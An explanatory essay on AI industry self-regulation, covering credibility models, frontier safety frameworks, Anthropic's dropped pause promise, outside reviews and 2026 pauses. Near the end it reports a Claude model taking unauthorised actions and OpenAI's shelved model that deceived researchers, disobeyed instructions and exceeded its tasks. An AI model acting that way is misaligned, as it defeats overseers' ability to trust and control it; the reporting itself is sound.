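# Industry self-regulation of AI: its forms, how each is enforced, and how far each can be trusted

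## What self-regulation means and what makes a promise credible

Industry self-regulation means that companies write, monitor or enforce the rules for their own industry, alone or together. Advertisers, commodity exchanges, doctors and toy makers have all worked this way, usually with some government involvement. In artificial intelligence (AI), the practice matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They publish policies on dangerous capabilities, sign pledges with governments, invite outside organisations to test their models and fund joint industry bodies. Most of these promises are voluntary. Their value to the public depends on whether they are credible, meaning that others have reason to expect a company to keep its word even when it would benefit from breaking it.

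### From one company's policy to co-regulation

The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), which draws on 23 schemes in consumer markets, uses "self-regulation" to mean that a group of firms agrees to act in prescribed ways under rules the firms decide themselves. Ogus's *Self-Regulation* (1997), a survey of the law-and-economics literature, notes that the word, taken literally, would also cover standards that a firm's managers set for that firm alone, though lawyers normally mean some collective constraint. Such single-firm standards are hard to leave out for AI, because so many of the important rules come from individual companies.

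The simplest form is therefore a company's own policy. The main example is a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. In a joint pledge, several companies sign the same text, often at a government's invitation. One example is the White House Accord, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and which he called "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Industry bodies also have staff and members, and some can discipline their members. Under co-regulation, companies write or run the rules and a public authority supervises or enforces them. The European Union's AI Act works partly in this way. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), industry has a large role in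 shaping the technical standards and codes of practice that turn the Act's general requirements into concrete obligations, and public authorities enforce them.

Ogus distinguishes how free a scheme is of government from how much legal force its rules have. These vary independently, so this range is not a single scale from weak to strong. For example, a government can help write a pledge that no court will enforce, and a legislature can attach fines to rules that companies wrote alone.

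People disagree about how much of this range counts as self-regulation. BBB National Programs, a US non-profit that runs self-regulatory schemes and so has a stake in the answer, takes a strict view. Its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) responds to a US executive order under which developers may show the government new models before release. It argues that such review is not self-regulation, because self-regulation requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare conduct with commitments. The model for this view is a body like the National Advertising Division in the United States, which refers advertisers who ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Amlan Mohanty, in a paper on AI governance in India, uses a nearly opposite definition, which includes a company's internal AI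 principles that the strict view excludes. He counts a scheme as self-regulation only if firms join freely, no court can enforce it and the penalties go no further than measures such as lost reputation or expulsion.

How self-regulation is defined can determine how well it is rated. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates industry self-regulation as the weakest of four ways to govern AI systems in use, partly because a trustworthy certificate needs an independent authority, and companies that set their own standards cannot fill that role. But the paper defines self-regulation as lacking any independent certifier, and it acknowledges that a consortium with accredited laboratories or outside auditors might score better. The broad sense is more useful for AI because it includes the weak forms and leaves open how strong they are.

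### The parts of a scheme and six questions about it

Every scheme can be described by the same five parts, though some may be missing or rudimentary. They are a rule, monitoring to find out whether the company follows it, disclosure of the result to others, a sanction for breaches, and a procedure for revision. A sanction can be any bad consequence for the company, such as bad publicity, expulsion, a fine or a blocked release. Six questions test how well these parts work.

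1. How precise is the rule? OpenAI promised in 2018 to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, cite the promise as a step against harmful racing. Outsiders could hardly say which rival would qualify, or how close is close.
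2. Who checks? *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined voluntary commitments by frontier developers, including those made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit, and found self-reporting to be the only accountability mechanism.
3. What does a breach cost, and does the cost fall on the company that committed it?
4. Who can change the rule? A company that owns its policy can remove an inconvenient part, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.
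5. Who is covered? From 1985 the US Direct Marketing Association kept a list of people who did not want sales calls. It could punish only its own members, and the government eventually judged the scheme ineffective and wrote binding rules with civil penalties.
6. What can the public see? Buyers of an AI system cannot inspect its safety for themselves, so reputation disciplines a developer only as far as outsiders learn what it did.

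According to the OECD, the success of self-regulation depends on how strong the commitments are, how much of the industry joins, how far members comply, and what the consequences are if they don't. For AI, revision and public visibility should also be separate criteria, because developers can rewrite their policies on their own and hold most of the evidence about their models.

### When breaking a promise pays

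Suppose a company weighs its promises by profit alone. It keeps one when

G < p × L

where G is the gain from breaking the promise, p is the probability that someone detects the breach, and L is the loss the company suffers on detection.

Suppose a developer has promised a month of safety testing before each release. Skipping the month would earn the developer $100 million in early sales, but there is a one-in-five chance that the breach would come out and lose it $400 million in contracts. The expected loss is $80 million, which is less than the gain, so the developer does better financially by breaking the promise. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to three in ten, the expected loss rises to $120 million, and the developer does better by keeping the promise even though the penalty hasn't changed.

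Because p and L multiply, a severe penalty does little if nobody is likely to discover the breach. L is also limited. Askell and colleagues observe that a company can lose no more than it is able to pay, which gives it reason to underweight the largest accidents. G varies with competition. A month's delay matters little when rivals are far behind and a great deal when they are about to release, so a promise made in good faith in a quiet year can fail in a competitive one even though nobody at the company has become less honest.

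The condition also includes only the company's own losses. Askell and colleagues stress that much of the harm from AI systems may fall on people who neither make nor buy them, and that companies will tend to underinvest in preventing it. A promise can therefore be credible and still much too weak. Askell and her two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, assume that companies care only about profit, but they consider this assumption pessimistic and do not think it describes real firms, whose staff and investors often care about what their products do. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so.

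Early formal models of AI races used a version of the same condition. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety risks exposure at each step of the race, which the paper treats as a simple form of regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) specifies that customers refuse the exposed developer's product, so the developer earns nothing from it. This penalty is heavier than in most markets, where a company caught breaking a promise may well keep most of its customers.

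### Why restraint is hard in a race

Safety is a collective problem because a company's gain from breaking a promise depends on what its rivals do. Askell and colleagues describe how a race to the bottom could start. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, and its rivals cut theirs to avoid falling behind. All end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, with most of the loss falling on its competitors. It predicts that purely self-interested developers would take much less care than is efficient.

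Suppose a company earns T = 5 in a period when it breaks a safety promise while its rivals comply, each company earns R = 3 when all comply, and each earns P = 1 when all break their promises. These numbers are again invented. If the companies face this choice only once, each earns more by breaking its promise, whatever the others do, provided that a company which complies alone earns less than 1. Trust does not help, because a company certain that its rivals will comply would still earn 5 by breaking its promise and 3 by keeping it.

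Repetition changes this, because rivals can retaliate. Suppose that once they notice a breach they stop complying for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company puts on the next period relative to the present one, and let k be the number of periods before rivals notice. A company that always complies earns R in every period. One that breaks earns T for k periods and P ever after. Complying is at least as good when

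R ≥ (1 − δ^k) × T + δ^k × P

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is one half. δ must therefore be at least 0.5 if rivals notice the cheating after one period, about 0.79 if they need three periods, and about 0.94 if they need twelve. Slow detection undermines restraint because the cheater keeps the gain for longer and the punishment comes later, when it counts for less.

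δ depends on both interest rates and the chance that the race will still be running next period. If a period is three months, interest alone might put δ at 0.97, high enough to meet these thresholds easily. But with three periods to detection, restraint then survives only if the chance of the race ending in any given quarter stays below about 18 per cent. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once and weaken the incentive to cooperate. A larger prize also raises the threshold. If breaking the promise while others comply is worth 50 instead of 5, the threshold for three periods rises to nearly 0.99. Conversely, T may be only slightly larger than R where speed is worth little, which leaves companies with less reason to race. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants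 can learn from the leader's mistakes.

The formula makes the strong assumption that all companies are alike. In practice, the condition must hold for each one separately, so restraint depends on the company with the most to gain from a breach. The formula also makes the strong assumption that everyone agrees on what a breach is. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can spend more or less on safety by degrees, can fall short without intending to, and may have no clear threshold for responding.

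Permanent retaliation is another generous assumption. Suppose rivals need three periods to notice cheating and then retaliate for only three. A cheat gains 2 in each of the first three periods and loses 2 in each of the next three. Any company that prefers money sooner comes out ahead by cheating, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it. But if retaliation were permanent, a single misunderstanding would end cooperation for good.

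This kind of retaliation has a deeper problem when the promise concerns safety. Rivals punish the violator by dropping their own safeguards, which also exposes the public to harm. A sanction that falls only on the violator would be much better.

### A model of voluntary safety commitments

A sanction of that sort is at the centre of the model that Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, set out. Two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Working safely costs money and is slower; working unsafely multiplies a developer's speed by s. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster, with probability p_r, and then loses everything it has gained. Comparing outcomes for the developers gives three zones:

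- If p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe work is best for the group and also wins out.
- If p_r is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe work is best for the group and wins out.
- Between the two values, safe work is best for the group but unsafe work wins out.

When s = 1.5, as in most of the simulations, the troublesome middle zone covers disaster risks from about 33 to about 78 per cent.

Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to work safely before a race begins. The pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. If a developer pledges and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down. A partner that punishes also slows itself down a little. A developer that declines to pledge may work unsafely without penalty. The simulation follows a population of 100 developers who tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

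In the lower part of the middle zone, the winning strategy is to pledge, work safely with anyone else who pledges, punish those who break their pledge, and work unsafely against anyone who refuses to pledge. The last element is important because it stops developers from staying outside the agreement and still profiting from the restraint of those inside. Pledges reduced unsafe behaviour in this zone when punishment was not very efficient. At low levels of risk, punishing all risk-taking suppressed gambles that were worth taking when the punishment was powerful and placed little burden on the punisher. Pledges avoided this problem. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

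The model supports voluntary commitments, but under conditions that matter for AI policy. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, developers that pledged and then worked unsafely persisted in the population. In the model, partners also see a breach in the round after it happens, so the results don't cover slow detection. Most important, a disaster wipes out only the risk-taker's own winnings. Taking a risk of catastrophe as high as one in three can therefore count as good for the group, because the group includes only the developers and nobody else gets hurt. Han and colleagues regard the freedom to decline the pledge and carry on as a strength, but once bystanders can suffer, it means the pledge doesn't cover some of the developers who could harm them.

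### Costly signals and tied hands

In that model, cheats sign the pledge along with everyone else. Others learn nothing from a signature that costs nothing, because a company gains as much from signing whether or not it intends to keep its word. An act is informative only if it costs an insincere company more than it is worth to that company, but a sincere company can still afford it. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

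A developer can make its safety promises more credible by opening its laboratory to outside inspectors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reputation for safety is worth $20 million to a developer and that hosting inspectors takes $5 million of staff time. A developer with nothing to hide gains $15 million by letting them in. One that is secretly cutting corners would spend the same $5 million and also face an even chance of an exposure that would cost it $100 million. It therefore refuses inspection, and outsiders can treat the refusal as evidence of a problem. A $5 million advertising campaign about safety would not distinguish the two developers, because it costs both the same.

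A company can also tie its hands by arranging in advance to lose money if it breaks its promise. This costs it little as long as it keeps the promise. Askell and colleagues write that an actor may deliberately create an incentive for itself as a commitment mechanism. In the earlier example, the developer stood to lose $400 million and faced a one-in-five chance of detection. It could sign contracts that pay customers a further $200 million if it is caught skipping the promised testing. The expected loss from skipping the tests would then rise from $80 million to $120 million, which makes the promise credible because breaking it is now worse for the company than keeping it.

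Both devices are weaker if the company controls them. If it can amend the contract, choose the inspectors or narrow what they may look at, it again has less to lose by cheating. Rivals can also build trust in stages. Askell and colleagues suggest that they open up a little at a time, with each step conditional on the other's last one, so that neither has much to gain from cheating at any one stage.

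### The case for self-regulation and the case against it

Defenders of self-regulation first point to its speed. Legislatures and agencies take a long time to change rules, and the OECD notes that industry schemes can often fill a gap sooner and adjust more easily afterwards. Ogus also argues that an industry body already knows the technology, so it spends less than a ministry would on writing sensible rules, interpreting them and spotting violations, and the industry pays the bill instead of taxpayers. Askell and colleagues warn that AI developers can relocate fairly easily, so strict national rules might lead countries to compete by offering lax ones.

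These are good arguments, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. The OECD's 23 case studies rest on material from governments, businesses and others, and most had no independent evaluation. The collection also leaves out areas where self-regulation had not worked, so it can show that such schemes sometimes succeed, but not how often. The argument from expertise is also weaker for AI than for advertising or toys. Developers know more about their models than officials do, but Askell and colleagues doubt that even people who understand the technical details can measure a system's safety well.

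The main objection to self-regulation is conflict of interest, because the rules would reduce the profits of the people who write them. Economists speak of regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, and Ogus quotes the remark that under self-regulation "regulatory capture is there from the outset". This bias can produce strict rules as well as lax ones. Professional bodies have often set demanding standards that kept newcomers out and prices up. The OECD finds that when a scheme needs agreement among many firms, they tend to settle for weaker provisions that everyone can accept. The conflict of interest also makes adaptability a risk, because a company that can change its rules quickly can discard a good one.

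Critics also fear that voluntary rules forestall law. The OECD records several schemes that industries set up to avoid more direct intervention, and the Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation* lists the wish to "head off" government regulation among the common motives for self-regulation. In AI, this complaint is called ethics washing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) takes the term from Wagner, who saw much of the debate on AI ethics as a way for companies to avoid regulation. It welcomes ethical principles as inspiration for lawmakers but argues that they cannot protect human rights, because they are not binding and are often too abstract to offer guidance.

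The White House Accord has revived the argument. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Ogus reviews studies of advertising and commodity exchanges which found that industry bodies began to enforce their rules aggressively only when they saw a threat of state intervention. If the same is true of AI, self-regulation needs a credible threat of legislation to work, and a scheme that removes that threat weakens its own enforcement.

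In the early 1990s, the threat of regulation failed to reform the American pay-per-call industry in time. Tens of thousands of people found charges on their telephone bills for services they had thought were free. The two trade associations opposed regulation and drew up their own plan, and several telephone companies introduced price warnings. Deception remained widespread, and in 1992 Congress passed a law that required the Federal Trade Commission to write rules. Most of the damage was to household budgets, and legislators could wait to see whether the industry would reform itself. Waiting could do more harm with AI. Askell and colleagues warn that consumers who judge a system's safety by its failures after release may face irreversible harm, and legislators who wait for a voluntary scheme to fail would run a similar risk.

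## Safety policies that companies write for themselves

In a safety framework, a company promises to apply stricter safeguards if a model has particular abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks, but the companies still write the contents.

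### One risk, from threshold to release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The policy covers four dangers: weapons made with known chemical or biological agents, weapons made with new ones, AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research, especially on AI itself.

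For known agents, a model reaches the capability threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For new agents, it reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose help the team would otherwise need. The weapon would have to be capable of damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

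Anthropic has found it harder than it expected to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its recent models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But it concedes that passing these tests is weak evidence that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

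Anthropic says that when it can't tell whether safeguards are needed, it adds them as a precaution. For known agents, these are the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it first activated in May 2025. Separate AI programs called classifiers screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) and guards against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

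At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with training and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only if the assessment relies heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

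Companies can face great commercial pressure when they apply these policies. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February 2025, senior safety staff warned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a new model could help people create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was days from release, and competitors were rushing out new models. Anthropic judged its stricter ASL-3 safeguards unnecessary for the model and released it later that month under its ordinary ones. It activated ASL-3 for newer models three months later.

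Anthropic has several ways to make exceptions. It can exempt trusted users from the classifiers. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the policy applies in doubtful cases. The company may also depart from safeguards it has described publicly if it tracks the change and reports it, usually some months later. If these are not enough, the board can amend the policy after consulting the trust.

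A safeguard can also lapse without anyone intending it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its view of the weapons risk over that period, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's notes on ai.rud.is about the 186-page document. The revised rating was still no higher than "low". Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but it had relied on an incomplete safeguard for most of a year.

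### How other companies' frameworks differ

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's rewritten framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. All three companies revise these documents often, so the details go out of date quickly.

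| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation of people; automated AI research; AI that evades control |
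| Lowest threshold for biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| What follows | Safeguards the company plans for itself, beside stricter ones it recommends to the industry | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | A written safety case before general release, plus stronger security |
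| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| If rivals are less careful | Some duties apply only if rivals are careful or far behind | May lower its safeguards, if it announces this and stays more protective than the rival | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The companies' policies differ mostly in scope. For example, Anthropic's has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, while the other two do.

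Meta's February 2025 framework was the strictest in one respect, because it committed Meta to stop developing any model it rated "critical" and not to release any model it rated "high". But Meta would rate a model critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the release of a comparable model by another company could lower the rating even if Meta's own model had not changed.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, went furthest towards numbers. In August 2025 it set itself the target that its models should answer fewer than one in twenty requests for restricted information, and lie less than half the time on a benchmark that tests honesty under pressure. Anyone with access to the models and the test questions could check such a rule, which can't be said of "significant help". Half the time is also a remarkably low standard of honesty, and a company that writes its own exam can easily combine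 a precise rule with a weak one.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to adding safeguards as its models improved. It also committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Anthropic defined the safeguards for levels 2 and 3 in detail but left those for level 4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. For those higher levels, it had therefore promised to pause if it couldn't provide protections that nobody had yet specified.

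The promise stayed in the policy through its first three revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Meanwhile Anthropic loosened some of the policy's rules. In October 2024 it reviewed the policy's first year and admitted several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one domain could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. In March 2025 Anthropic gave up a commitment to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below.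 In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. A rushed test can be worse than a late one, and the company judged that none of the lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe. But Anthropic itself both found the rules difficult or unsuitable and decided to relax them.

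On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and replaced the promise to pause with two lists. The first contained what Anthropic planned to do regardless of what its rivals did. The second contained the stronger measures that it thought the whole industry needed, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous, so even its own staff often couldn't be certain whether a model had crossed one, and this made a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness. Third, the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which considered its own top security standard for model weights "currently not possible"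 and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the missing levels loosely, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

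These reasons explain why the promise had become hard to keep, but not whether Anthropic should have kept it. A promise to stop if safety proves impossible matters most when safety does prove impossible, and Anthropic withdrew it as that point approached. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, the company had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

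Much of the reaction treated the change as a broken promise, including PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Max Tegmark, a physicist and prominent critic of AI companies, blamed the companies for the race they now offered as an excuse. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn voluntary commitments into law (remarks reproduced in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*).

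Anthropic has a partial defence. It had always called the policy a living document, and it changed the text openly instead of ignoring the rule until it was caught. GovAI considers an honest statement of what a company will do better than a promise it is unlikely to keep, though it worries that rivals may now weaken their own frameworks. Honesty matters here because a false promise could persuade legislators that they need not act. Still, anyone who had relied on the 2023 promise learned that Anthropic's board could remove it, and the board can also remove its replacement.

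### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause mainly with duties to publish. The first duty is to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend). Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an in-house method that would match all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific, and meeting it probably made the classifiers better. If Anthropic had missed it, the policy would only have required the company to report the failure.

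Every three to six months, Anthropic has to produce a risk report explaining what its models can do, how its safeguards work, how much danger remains and why the benefits justify it. About once a year, an outside firm is also to check whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. METR (2026) later published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines.

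The second report shows how much can depend on the wording of a threshold. Anthropic counts AI research as dangerously automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally made training nine times more effective in a year, they would now make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

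On 8 July 2026 Anthropic amended this definition so that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The company explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a sensible aim. But the August report applied the amended test to Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, only one week after the change.

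In the public version of that report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers closest to the question, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

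Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, but the difference matters because the policy requires outside review only if two conditions are both met. The report must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded is past this threshold, and the public version must omit so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic or its trustees decide whether each condition is met. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not done so for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

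METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, by agreement with Anthropic, but with weaker rights than the policy gives official reviewers in a compulsory review, who may publish any criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether, although it removed nothing. For a second, much deeper study, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word about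 evidence it can't show.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic then changed its answer, announcing on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market flotation, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a document dated one day earlier, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Both can be true, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. But the rule on outside review refers to a model that has crossed the threshold, and it isn't clear that a forecast about unnamed future models triggers it. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

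Under the 2025 wording, crossing a threshold barred Anthropic from continuing without the required safeguards. In November 2026, it required Anthropic to carry out a list of its own plans, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. Only the clauses about competitors could still oblige Anthropic to delay.

### When a rival is less careful

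Anthropic's current policy has three clauses that depend on what competitors do. If the company has built or is about to build a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it must match them or delay. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up but does not necessarily have to delay.

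OpenAI's 2025 clause, by contrast, starts with a duty to have safeguards, which the company may relax if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. The two approaches look alike when companies know what their rivals are doing, but differ a great deal when they don't. If OpenAI can't confirm that a rival has been reckless, its own safeguards stay in place. If Anthropic can't confirm that it leads or that its rivals are careful, the first two clauses of its policy don't apply and it has no duty to delay. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies.

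The second clause is especially hard to satisfy. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a believable slowdown would need several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It said that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026). If so, Anthropic should not expect to have strong evidence about every competitor, and one secretive company could release it from the duty.

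The argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival does so is stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's model without safeguards creates a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe this year, and that your own model would create the same chance if you removed its safeguards. If the danger comes from people using a model to build a weapon, and the rival's model already gives them all the help that yours could, removing your safeguards leaves the total close to 2 per cent. If the danger comes from a model escaping its developer's control, your model adds its own risk to the rival's. Assuming the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4 per cent, so relaxing your safeguards roughly doubles the danger.

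Anthropic's policy applies the same competitor clauses to both kinds of risk. Even for weapons, the argument for these clauses holds only if a rival model is equally capable and equally easy to obtain, and a company under pressure has an incentive to conclude that one is. If several companies have such clauses, one reckless release can also lead them to lower their standards in turn. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival slows this process, but each step can still lower the standard for the next.

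Anthropic's other argument is that a careful company should stay at the frontier, where it can do useful research and influence other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy good practices because they compete for the same staff and customers. That can happen, and the spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is some evidence for it. But any developer can believe it is the careful one. The argument also gives little indication of how cautious a leading company can be before it falls behind.

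Events in 2026 suggest that a company can withstand some delay for the sake of safety. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July, in one of which a Claude model took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. On 30 November it went further and delayed its next model's pre-training, the first long stage of training, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic wanted the time to improve alignment and to make its model weights harder to steal. Its shares rose about 7 per cent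 when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

One morning's share price is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is much less than the open-ended pause that the 2023 policy could have required. But Anthropic had argued that a company that stops alone only changes who leads, and it stopped alone for a while without obvious harm to itself. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

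Amodei presented the November delay as Anthropic's own initiative and not a response to any incident. It came twelve days after a public statement that attacked the company's risk-taking and has since gathered more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. This lets the company be more cautious than its rules require, but also lets it decide alone when to resume.

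### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. But in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The New York Times also attributed the decision to a failure to meet safety standards (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

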